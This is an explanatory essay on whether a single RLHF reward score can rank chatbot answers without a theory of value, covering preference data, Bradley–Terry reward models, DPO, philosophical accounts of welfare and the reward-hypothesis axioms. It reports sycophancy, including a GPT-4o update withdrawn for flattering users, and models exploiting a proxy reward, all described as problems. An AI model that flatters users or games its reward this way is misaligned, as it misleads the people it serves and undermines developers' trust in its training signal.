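# Scalar Reward and Preference Signals: Can One Metric Rank AI Outputs Without a Theory of Value?

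## How human reactions become one score for AI outputs

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is trained in two phases. First, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Then, in post-training, developers shape the model to answer questions usefully and safely. In much of post-training, a scoring program gives each of the model's answers a single number, the scalar reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic, the number can record whether it was right. Many questions allow no such check, so developers base the number on people's reactions, such as what they choose, rate, applaud or keep using. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

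Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. In answer A, the chatbot warmly tells her that anyone would have felt hurt and that her anger was fair. In answer B, it tells her that by her own account she broke a promise first, and that an apology might mend things. Answer A is more pleasant to read, but B is more accurate. A developer who wants to predict what she will like on the spot would probably score A higher, while one who cares whether the sisters are on speaking terms next month might prefer B, though nobody will know the outcome for weeks. Scoring the answers seems to require a theory of value, which is an account of what makes something good, for a person or in general. Developers use RLHF in the hope of getting the scores from people instead, without ever having to write such a theory down.

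### Where the score comes from

The most common data for scoring AI outputs are people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, explains that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often mark their preference on a rating scale that also records its strength. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while the eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work has none, so the rater must favor one answer. Developers then usually discard the strength and keep only the winner. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at larger scale. The resulting preference signal is purely relative, so the winner may be wrong, only less so than the other answer.

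Raters can score a single answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Developers often convert these ratings into comparisons, although ratings look more absolute. For example, those who work with UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset, pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Users of a finished product give approval signals, which are explicit reactions to a single answer, such as a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward in an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar effort at Meta, whose developers trained a model to predict the heart-shaped "love" reaction from a million conversations, 100,000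 of which contained one. The highest-scoring answers were emotionally rich and empathetic, and many were farewells. The model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so its developers judged it useful only for tone and style, a sensible restriction that comes from their own view of what the heart measures.

Engagement signals measure use, so they need no explicit verdict. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) aim to raise engagement with Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They split engagement into breadth (how much of a week-long test a user engages in at all) and depth (the total engagement of those who engage). They cannot train on these measures directly, so they build substitutes. Paid raters compare two replies and pick the more engaging one. Models predict what users will do next: continue the conversation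 within ten minutes, tap a heart, tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. Nie and colleagues rely mainly on the raters' choices because behaviour in the live product is noisy even after heavy filtering. They keep only two of the behavioural predictions, continuation and thumbs-up, and use them to select which answers the chatbot should learn to imitate.

A hedonic measure would report how pleasant the exchange was for the person who had it. None of the signals above does this, though the heart comes closest. Reviewers at Meta who read through the data found hearts on encouraging messages and happy endings, but also on factual answers that seemed correct. A user can tap a heart out of pleasure, gratitude or agreement, and the data look the same in each case.

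The judge can also be another language model, mainly because this costs less. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements have little noise but more bias. People still have to write the AI judge's instructions. One widely used prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, without weighting them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the judge decides which of two answers better fits a principle from a written list. Newer methods use a rubric for each prompt, with a weight or priority on every item. One such rubric, for a request to suggest museum exhibits, has a hard rule that the answer must contain exactly five artifacts and a softer principle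 that the language should stimulate curiosity.

Large developers mix several of these sources. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and says that their relative weights affect the resulting model. The weights set how much more users must like an answer to make up for a given loss of accuracy. In the example of the woman who quarrelled with her sister, they may well determine whether A or B scores higher.

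### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI published in 2022. Developers start with a language model already trained on example conversations to answer questions rather than just continue text. The model then produces several answers to each prompt. InstructGPT produced four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Raters rank the answers, and each ranking gives a comparison for every pair, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons.

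Next comes the reward model, which predicts the score of an answer that no rater has seen. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r. To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians know from ranking sports teams:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

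The chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Adding a hundred to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and a high score alone is no evidence that an answer is good.

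Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' choices as likely as possible. For each comparison, it computes a penalty, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), and changes the model to reduce it. If the model already scores the winner 3 points higher, the penalty is about 0.05 and the scores barely change. If it scores the loser 3 points higher, the penalty is about 3.05 and the scores change much more.

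*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes raters' choices. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value with a personal bias added, and picks whichever answer then looks better. The difference between a rater's biases on the two answers follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. If it followed a normal distribution instead, the result would be a different model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. The first condition matters more here than the choice of curve, because the derivation starts from the assumption that each answer's true value is the same for everyone, and treats differences between raters as deviations from that value.

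Sun and colleagues also show how little comparison data a reward model has for each answer. On Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, about 130 models had taken part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. An answer in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one. The reward model can therefore only work by generalising from features that answers share, and its score for a new answer is a prediction of how raters would judge an answer they never saw.

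In the last step, developers train the chatbot itself. Researchers call it the policy, π, and treat it as a set of probabilities over possible answers. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the procedure raises or lowers the probability of similar answers. The aim is to maximise

average score − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π_base is the model at the start of this step and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty is there because the reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that developers want, and a policy that drifts too far can find answers that score well for bad reasons. β sets how strongly training pushes towards high scores. (Many texts, Lambert's included, put β in front of the penalty instead, so that a large β there means a gentle push.)

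This objective has an exact solution, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses in its survey of how training merges people's judgements. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), so the size of a score gap matters as well as its direction. Sun and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry is dispensable because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough for a developer who generates ten answers and keeps the best, but under the penalised objective, two reward models that agree on every ranking can still produce different chatbots.

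Since 2023 many developers have used direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that skips the separate reward model. The exact solution can be rearranged to give an answer's score, up to a constant, from its probabilities before and after training. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on differences between scores, so developers can adjust the chatbot directly on the raters' choices. The score is still implicit in the chatbot's own probabilities, and the method relies on the same assumption about how choices reveal it.

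### What training does to a divided verdict

Suppose four raters compare the two answers about the sisters, and three of them prefer A. Bradley–Terry scores that match this split must satisfy σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.75, which gives a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(β × 1.10), or 3^β. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, β = 1 makes the odds 3 to 1, and the chatbot gives A 75% of the time, in proportion to the votes. With β = 3 the odds become 27 to 1, and the chatbot gives A about 96% of the time. It gives B, the accurate answer, only about 4% of the time, although a quarter of the raters preferred it.

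The result also depends on how often the original model gave each answer. If it had written A only one time in ten, β = 3 would have raised that to 75%, because multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 27 gives 3 to 1. These calculations assume only two possible answers, a perfect fit and training that runs to its optimum. Real figures would differ, but when β exceeds 1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would still favour the majority answer more strongly than the raters did.

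Whether that is a fault depends on why the fourth rater disagreed. Perhaps all four would favour A on reflection, and one was tired or misread the question. Then 75% is a noisy measurement of a unanimous view, and 96% is closer to the truth. Or perhaps one person in four, asking about a quarrel of their own, wants to hear that they broke a promise. Then there was no error to correct, and training has removed most of those people's chance of getting the answer they wanted. The comparisons are identical in the two cases, so the fitted scores can't be used to distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one common truth. Many developers also reduce each set of votes to its majority before fitting, which removes the dissenting vote from the data and makes the fitted gap larger than ln 3.

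### Theories of value and three senses of the question

Philosophers usually sort accounts of what is good for a person into three families. Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good for someone in itself, and only pain is bad. Preference theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want or, in some versions, what they would want if they were well informed. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Accounts also differ on whether there is one basic kind of value (value monism), as hedonism holds, or several that do not reduce to one (value pluralism), as most objective-list theories hold.

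Each signal matches a theory of value only loosely: enjoyment with hedonism, choices with preference theories, and a rubric with an objective list. A hedonist could favour answer B if the apology spares the woman months of misery. A preference theorist would have to ask whether she most wants comfort tonight or a sister who speaks to her, and a rater's choice between two texts is weak evidence about either. Someone who holds an objective list theory would credit B for its truth and A for its kindness.

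Critics who claim that a single score "imposes a theory of value" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Scoring assumes that all outputs can be placed on one scale. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so they cannot record what philosophers call incomparability, where neither answer is better and yet they are not equally good. This may happen when one answer is warm and the other is honest, and the two qualities are too different to compare. A tie button does not help, since a tie means the answers are equal. Scoring makes this assumption even when someone trains a private chatbot on her own reactions alone. The assumption does not require monism, the view that there is only one basic value, because a pluralist can also rank options, as people do when they weigh rent against daylight in choosing a flat.

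Scoring also requires a decision about how to combine different people's judgements. The private chatbot doesn't need one, and neither does a panel of raters who all agree. Every other case needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many judgements into one ranking. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a mixed group is such a rule, even if nobody chose it as one. The result also depends on who is on the panel. The gap of ln 3 came from a panel with three warm-hearted raters out of four, and a panel of family therapists might have reversed its sign.

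Someone must also decide which human reaction counts as evidence of quality. This decision comes before any fitting, and more data of the same kind cannot undo it. Nie and colleagues treat a user's next message as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content", which is reasonable for a product whose stated purpose includes entertainment. In the quarrel example, the same signal would give answer B a zero in the training data if the woman read it and went to see her sister instead of replying within ten minutes.

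## Philosophical arguments about pleasure, preference and neutrality

### Scoring answers by how good they feel

A developer who scored a chatbot's answers by how pleasant they are to read would be openly adopting hedonism. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), called pain and pleasure "two sovereign masters" that determine both what people do and what they ought to do. The fourth chapter explains how to measure them. For one person, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Bentham then adds the chance that further pleasures will follow (fecundity), the chance that pains will not (purity), and the number of people affected (extent).

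In the example of the woman who quarrelled with her sister, answer A takes her side, while answer B tells her that she broke a promise first and might apologise. If she reports how good she feels on finishing each one, A probably scores higher. Bentham would approve of counting pleasure but object that her report counts too little of it. The report covers only intensity at one moment. It omits fecundity (whether the pleasure leads to more pleasure) and purity (whether it avoids leading to pain), and an apology might do better on both. It also omits extent, the number of people affected, because nobody records the sister's feelings.

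Fuller accounts would need an instrument like the "hedonimeter" that the Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), a machine that continuously registers the height of a person's pleasure. The quantity of happiness between two moments is then the area under the curve, ∫h(t)dt, where h(t) is the height at time t. Suppose answer A raises the woman's pleasure by 5 units for an hour, then leaves it at −1 for thirty hours because the quarrel drags on, for a total of −25. Answer B lowers it by 2 units for an hour, then leaves it at +1 for thirty hours once she has apologised, for a total of 28. A is ahead by 7 units after one hour, but B is ahead by 53 after 31 hours. Even with a perfect hedonimeter, the developer would still have to decide how long to measure, and that decision can reverse the ranking.

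Measuring each person's pleasure would still leave open how to add up pleasure across people. *Mathematical Psychics* contains no such measurements, and Edgeworth argued that mathematics could still be useful with only rough estimates of more and less pleasure. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) explains that he modelled each individual as a function that included a capacity for pleasure. If people differ in that capacity, maximising total pleasure means giving more resources to those who get more pleasure from them. A chatbot trained to maximise this total would favour users who react strongly over those who are hard to please.

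John Stuart Mill, who grew up among Bentham's followers, agreed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, but he held that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Of two pleasures, the higher is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, even when it brings more discontent. This test is close to collecting preference data, with a demanding condition on who may be a rater. Mill would want raters who have experienced both being soothed and understanding their own mistakes, and he would probably expect them to choose a response that helps the user understand a mistake over one that soothes.

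Mill's theory depends heavily on who counts as a qualified rater. He knew that some people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure drift back to the lower kind, and he explained this by saying they had lost their capacity for the higher. That may sometimes be true, but it also lets him dismiss evidence against his ranking. A developer would be making the same move by discarding the ratings of everyone who liked flattery, on the ground that they had lost their taste for candour.

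The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that pleasure of any quality is all that matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a machine that could give people any experience, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe the experience was real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do. Similarly, answer A gives the woman the experience of having been in the right, whether or not she was. If she wants to know whether she was, a measure of how she feels won't show whether the answer gave her what she asked for.

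People's refusals are weaker evidence against hedonism than they seem. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave for real life, and many preferred to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from attachment to the life one already has. A hedonist can also say that people are wrong about what is good for them. But a developer who says so gives up any claim to neutrality, because the score would then override what users say they want.

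### Why economists turned to preference

Economists first met these difficulties as a problem of measurement. In 1871 the English economist William Stanley Jevons adopted Bentham's first four dimensions in "Theory of Pleasure and Pain", a chapter of his book *The Theory of Political Economy*. An anonymous reviewer objected that doing mathematics with pleasure requires statements such as that the pleasure of a beefsteak is to that of a glass of beer as five to four, and that such statements mean nothing in particular. Jevons himself wrote that "a unit of pleasure or of pain is difficult even to conceive." A contributor to *Economic essays* later remarked that even such an enthusiast for mathematical analysis seemed to doubt that utility could be measured. Jevons still believed that amounts of feeling drive people to buy and sell, but only the buying and selling could be observed.

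The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another from the same income. Each can say which of two things they prefer, but their answers do not put their satisfactions on a common scale. Robbins later told the story of a Brahmin who, after hearing an official explain Bentham's principles, objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but he concluded that science could not settle the disagreement and that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption. The same disagreement could arise over Edgeworth's capacities for pleasure.

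In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to explain consumer choice without referring to inner satisfaction. His approach, which became known as revealed preference, starts from purchases and a consistency condition. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, she must not buy y at other prices when she could have afforded x. An economist can check this from her receipts. If her purchases meet a slightly stronger condition that also rules out longer cycles, the economist can give every basket a number such that she always buys the highest-numbered one within her budget. Economists still called these numbers utilities, but the numbers now represented the order of her choices rather than an amount of feeling.

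Revealed preference theory looked neutral because it relies on what people choose, whatever their reasons. A monk may choose the plainer of two meals out of discipline, a runner for her health, and someone else because she likes the taste. The theory works equally well for all three. Preference signals in AI training have the same appeal, because a developer can record that a rater picked answer B without deciding whether her reason was a good one.

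But Samuelson's condition only describes consistent behaviour. The claim that people are better off when they get what they choose is a further, moral claim. Economists make it when they call a policy an improvement because people would choose it, and developers make it when they treat the answers people pick as better.

### The case for neutrality

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, defended the further claim with his principle of preference autonomy. He argued that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for them. A developer who replaces people's choices with a list of worthwhile things has to justify claiming to know better than they do what is good for them. Deferring to people's choices also lets a developer serve both the monk and the lentil lover. Another version of the argument does not depend on welfare. Answer A may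 be bad for the woman, but she is an adult asking about her own family, so she should decide which kind of answer she wants.

Harsanyi also offered a theorem about groups, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Suppose that each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, are consistent enough for a utility function Uᵢ to represent them. Suppose that an AI system's preferences are consistent in the same way, that everyone shares the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

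U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Deferring to a unanimous group is a very modest moral premise, but together with the consistency conditions it produces a single score for everything. It doesn't determine how much weight each person gets in that score. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who did not know which of these people she would turn out to be should give herself an equal chance of being each. This is an argument about fairness, and a neutral developer would need it or a rival argument before computing any score for a group.

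In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the method of training on a learned reward model as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm, the user's preferences, and the legal or social framework", provided that the user can supply enough feedback. The claim covers one system serving one user. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside whose preferences a system should follow, how to combine several people's preferences, and when the system should disobey.

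They support this by defining a history as a complete record of what a system has observed and done, and H as the set of histories in which the system behaves as it should. As long as H contains at least one history, there is a suitable reward, which the system receives every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to H. A system that earns the most reward must therefore stay within H. The argument does not depend on why a history belongs to H, so a utilitarian could fill H with happy histories and a follower of Kant could fill it with histories free of lies.

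A reward can encode the verdicts of very different moral theories, but someone has to reach those verdicts first. Leike and colleagues treat this as the practical question of whether a reward model can learn the right function from a manageable amount of data. They expect learning a user's intentions to be feasible because most people manage to learn those of others. But whether there is enough feedback depends on what it is about as well as its quantity. A million ratings of how pleasant an answer was will train a reward model to predict pleasantness very accurately. If the user cares most about truth, a million more won't help unless pleasant answers also happen to be true. Reward modelling can usefully accept almost any kind of judgement, but someone still has to choose which kind to collect.

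In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) questions what he calls the simple thesis, that researchers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, much as utilitarianism does. It is less obvious how to use this method for moral views that give people rights no gain in the total can override, or that require only that everyone has enough.

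The argument from H resolves this in principle, because H could contain only histories in which the system violates nobody's rights. In practice a reward model learns an approximation, and it may score a violation as a loss of points that the system can earn back elsewhere. A developer with a rights-based view would then find it harder than a utilitarian would to train the intended chatbot, even with the same software and amount of feedback.

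### Which preferences should count

Deference to people's preferences is most attractive when they know what they are choosing. The woman might prefer answer A only because she has forgotten the message in which she made the promise. If she would switch to B after rereading it, following her present choice does not obviously respect her wishes. Gabriel points out that addiction and giving too little weight to the future also lead people to choose things that harm them.

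Preferences can be well informed and still be a poor guide, because people adapt to what they can get. Gabriel cites the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who observed that a person with few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than someone raised in comfort. For example, a man whose letters to public offices have always gone unanswered may give a chatbot five stars for two vague sentences about his housing claim. Training the chatbot on his ratings would reinforce vague answers, even though he needs more help than they provide.

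An AI system may also change the preferences used to judge it. Suppose that in January a user values a candid answer at 6 and a flattering one at 4. After three months with a flattering chatbot, she values them at 3 and 8. The chatbot has served her well by her April preferences but badly by her January ones. If developers keep retraining on current reactions, the reward for flattery grows as users come to prefer it. The problem is milder if they train once, on the choices of paid raters who never use the product over time.

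Asking what an informed person would want helps when people have changed their minds because they learned something. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some changes come from drift, or from an addictive or oppressive environment, and leave a person no better informed than before. The user above may know the same facts in April as in January. A developer could average her earlier and later preferences, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each. Or the developer could count only legitimate changes, which requires explaining how acquiring a taste differs from being manipulated into one.

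Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) attacks the link between choice and welfare. He distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you ill, you have sympathy, and ending the torture would also make you feel better. If knowing about it does not make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, you have a commitment. You may act on a commitment knowing that another choice would leave you better off. Economists can define utility so that everyone always maximises it, but then a person's utility no longer indicates how well her life is going.

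A rater may enjoy answer A more but pick B because she believes that chatbots owe people the truth, while another picks B because she finds bluntness entertaining. Their clicks look the same, even though the first rater made a moral judgement against her own enjoyment and the second expressed a taste. Sen suggested asking people to rank their own possible preference orderings, which would let someone say that she would rather be a person who prefers B, but a choice between two texts does not record this.

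In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), Harsanyi accepted that not all preferences should count. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He counted only true preferences, and he excluded antisocial ones, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed they are. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help her hurt someone else.

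Both exclusions are reasonable, but neither comes from the preferences themselves. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, and whether people choose more rationally when calm than when angry, if the question is whether they have been wronged. They also have to decide whether a restaurant owner who hopes the place across the road will fail is malicious or merely competitive. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Full-Stack Alignment* about later repairs, such as economists' practice of setting aside choices made under addiction. The information filter cannot replace the moral one either. Gabriel notes, following the philosopher David Hume, that someone with complete information and sound reasoning can still want to harm themselves or others.

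A developer might try to avoid the problem by letting each user decide which of her own choices should count. One user might say in the morning that the chatbot should ignore whatever she applauds after midnight. This would be an improvement, since the correction comes from her. But the developer must still have decided that her morning judgment overrides her late-night one, and a spiteful user may endorse his own spite at any hour. Counting every choice is not neutral either, because it gives a click made in ignorance or under pressure the same weight as a considered one.

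### Replacing bare preferences with richer models of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They reject what they call preferentism, which combines four assumptions: that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

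Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference ranks one option above another but omits the reason, and that people construct preferences from richer concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. The missing reasons matter when a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated. If a hundred raters prefer answer B because it is honest, and B is also shorter, their choices fit both a rule that favours honesty and a rule that favours brevity. Only their reasons would show which rule they had in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling decisions in stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several distinct standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then chooses. Some options may remain incomparable, which the next section discusses mathematically.

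They accept scalar rewards for some tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework. In these cases people usually know how they want to trade price against quality or correctness against length, and one number can summarise the result. They also observe that raters in RLHF seldom report what they personally want. Developers ask them which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so the raters are judging how well an answer meets a standard. If so, RLHF is not neutral between standards, because the question raters answer already contains one.

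Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant as the target for a general-purpose assistant. This assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, leave room for her values to develop, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. They think society will have to settle the details collectively. The proposal openly relies on a view of what assistants are for, and that view explains why answer B might be right even if the woman would have picked A.

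Edelman and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel, want "thick models of value", which are representations that can distinguish lasting values from impulses, slogans and addictions. A thick model would limit what can count as a value and record how values support each other, much as a grammar limits sentences without dictating what anyone says. They criticise the common alternative of writing values down in ordinary language, because an instruction such as "be helpful" does not settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They also argue that preference data need a theory of value from the start, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite and somebody must choose which ones to ask about. This is slightly too strong, because a developer can sample from the questions users send without any theory of what matters. The sample will then give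 more weight to common questions than to important ones, which few developers would defend as a principle.

Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would consider in choosing a response. One person who first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether moving from one such value to another makes a person wiser, and their judgements form a graph from which the method selects the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not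 won.

Edelman and colleagues say their approach can respect many visions of a good life without imposing any of them, but this is only partly convincing. The method counts something as a value only if people use it in making choices and do not want it merely as a means to something else. It treats "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological statement and uses the interview to look for the real value underneath. For some believers, though, obedience to scripture is the value, and the mentors matter because they help the girl to obey. Replacing obedience with access to mentors therefore means taking a position on religious ethics. That position may be a good one, and the 89% suggests that most people can live with the results, but a believer has grounds to say that the method's definition of a value excluded hers. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly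 theoretical, with few implementations.

### A score that people agree to use

Gabriel thinks it unlikely that any current moral theory contains the whole truth. Even if someone found one that did, other people could reasonably still disagree, and building AI on it would impose it on them. He therefore asks which principles people with different values could accept as fair. They might agree on a principle for different reasons, as religious and secular people can both support human rights. They might ask what they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. Or they might deliberate and vote.

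This suggests a modest defence of scalar rewards. The decathlon uses a published table to convert performances in ten events, including a sprint and a javelin throw, into points. The table sets how many centimetres of high jump make up for a slow 1,500 metres, and no fact about athletics makes any one rate correct. Hardly anyone minds, because the athletes know the table and enter by choice, and the officials claim only that it decides who wins. A developer could similarly say that a score is a convention for training a useful product, adopted by a fair procedure, and does not define what makes an answer good.

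Ranking outputs with one number does not presuppose one true scale of value, because people can agree to rank things for a purpose without believing that the ranking reflects a deeper quantity. A fair procedure also gives users who disagree with the result a reason to accept it, which a developer's private theory of the good would not.

The defence is not morally neutral, because Gabriel's procedures start from the conviction that people are free and equal, which Robbins's Brahmin would have rejected. That conviction is far less contentious than hedonism, and a developer should be willing to defend it. The procedures also need rules about who takes part and how to count their votes. Gabriel does not claim to have found a perfect procedure, and he acknowledges that choosing those rules may raise the original problem again.

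Consent also has to be real, or at least something that people would plausibly give. A user who taps thumbs-up is judging one answer, not agreeing that such taps should shape a chatbot for millions of others or count for more than accuracy. A decathlete can look up how the scoring weighs her events against each other, but a chatbot's users usually cannot see how much weight the developer gave to being liked and to being correct. A developer could publish the weights and let an assembly of users debate them, but the users could consent only for themselves, and the woman's sister also has a stake in which answer the chatbot gives.

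A fair vote also cannot make a measurement accurate. Suppose an assembly chooses thumbs-up data because its members want a chatbot that helps people with their problems. If users mostly give a thumbs-up to responses that comfort them, training will produce a comforting chatbot, and the assembly will have authorised something it did not want. Decathletes do not have this problem because they are competing for points. The assembly chose the ratings as a means to getting help with problems, so its members have a reason to keep checking whether the ratings track that help, and to change the signal if they do not.

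## Mathematical results on what a single number can represent

Even if users agreed on exactly what they wanted from a chatbot, a developer would still have to express it as a number. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the system receives at each step.

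*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which goals the hypothesis covers. It treats a goal as a ranking of outcomes and proves that a suitable reward exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published four of these in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns time.

### Four conditions on a ranking

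In the example of the quarrelling sisters, answer A takes the woman's side and answer B tells her she broke a promise first. Suppose a third answer, C, insults her, and she prefers B to A and A to C. Since a chatbot picks its words partly at random, she also has to rank gambles, such as a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of C.

Completeness requires that, for any two answers or gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference means that both would satisfy her equally, which is different from having no view.

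Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Few people would defend a circular personal ranking, but a group can produce one even when no member has one, as the next section explains.

Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged. If someone prefers B to A, they must also prefer a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C. When the coin lands on C, their choice makes no difference, and when it doesn't, they would rather have B.

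Since A lies between B and C, continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives her B with probability p and C otherwise.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains how to turn break-even points into scores. The best answer, B, scores 1 and the worst, C, scores 0. If her break-even point for A is 0.7, then A scores 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if her ranking satisfies all four axioms, ranking gambles by their average score gives the order she prefers. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

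In a reward model, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how often raters prefer one to the other, whereas in expected utility theory it reflects how much risk someone would take to get the preferred one. Almost every rater may prefer an answer with a typo corrected, but few people would risk getting an insulting answer for that correction. The two gaps agree only if raters are equally error-prone in every comparison, and they probably make fewer errors when two answers differ by a single word. A large gap in a reward model may therefore reflect an obvious improvement rather than an important one.

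Some reasonable policies violate independence. The following example adapts one from Bowling and colleagues to chatbots. Suppose a developer wants the greatest average helpfulness, provided that average safety does not fall below zero. One way of answering scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 10 and −2. The developer must prefer the first, because the second breaks the safety limit. If each is mixed half and half with a very cautious way of answering that scores 0 and 2, the averages become (2, 1) and (5, 0). Both mixtures respect the limit, so the developer now prefers the second. Mixing both with the same third option has reversed the developer's preference, so no single score can represent this policy if the developer simply maximises its average.

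Absolute prohibitions violate continuity. If a developer would accept no risk of the chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent, then no gamble that includes this outcome is as good as a dull but safe answer, however small the chance. A very large penalty comes close to a prohibition, but with a penalty of a million points, the developer would still accept a risk of about one in a million to gain one point of helpfulness. This conflict with continuity is the exact form of Gabriel's worry about rights that no gain in the total can override.

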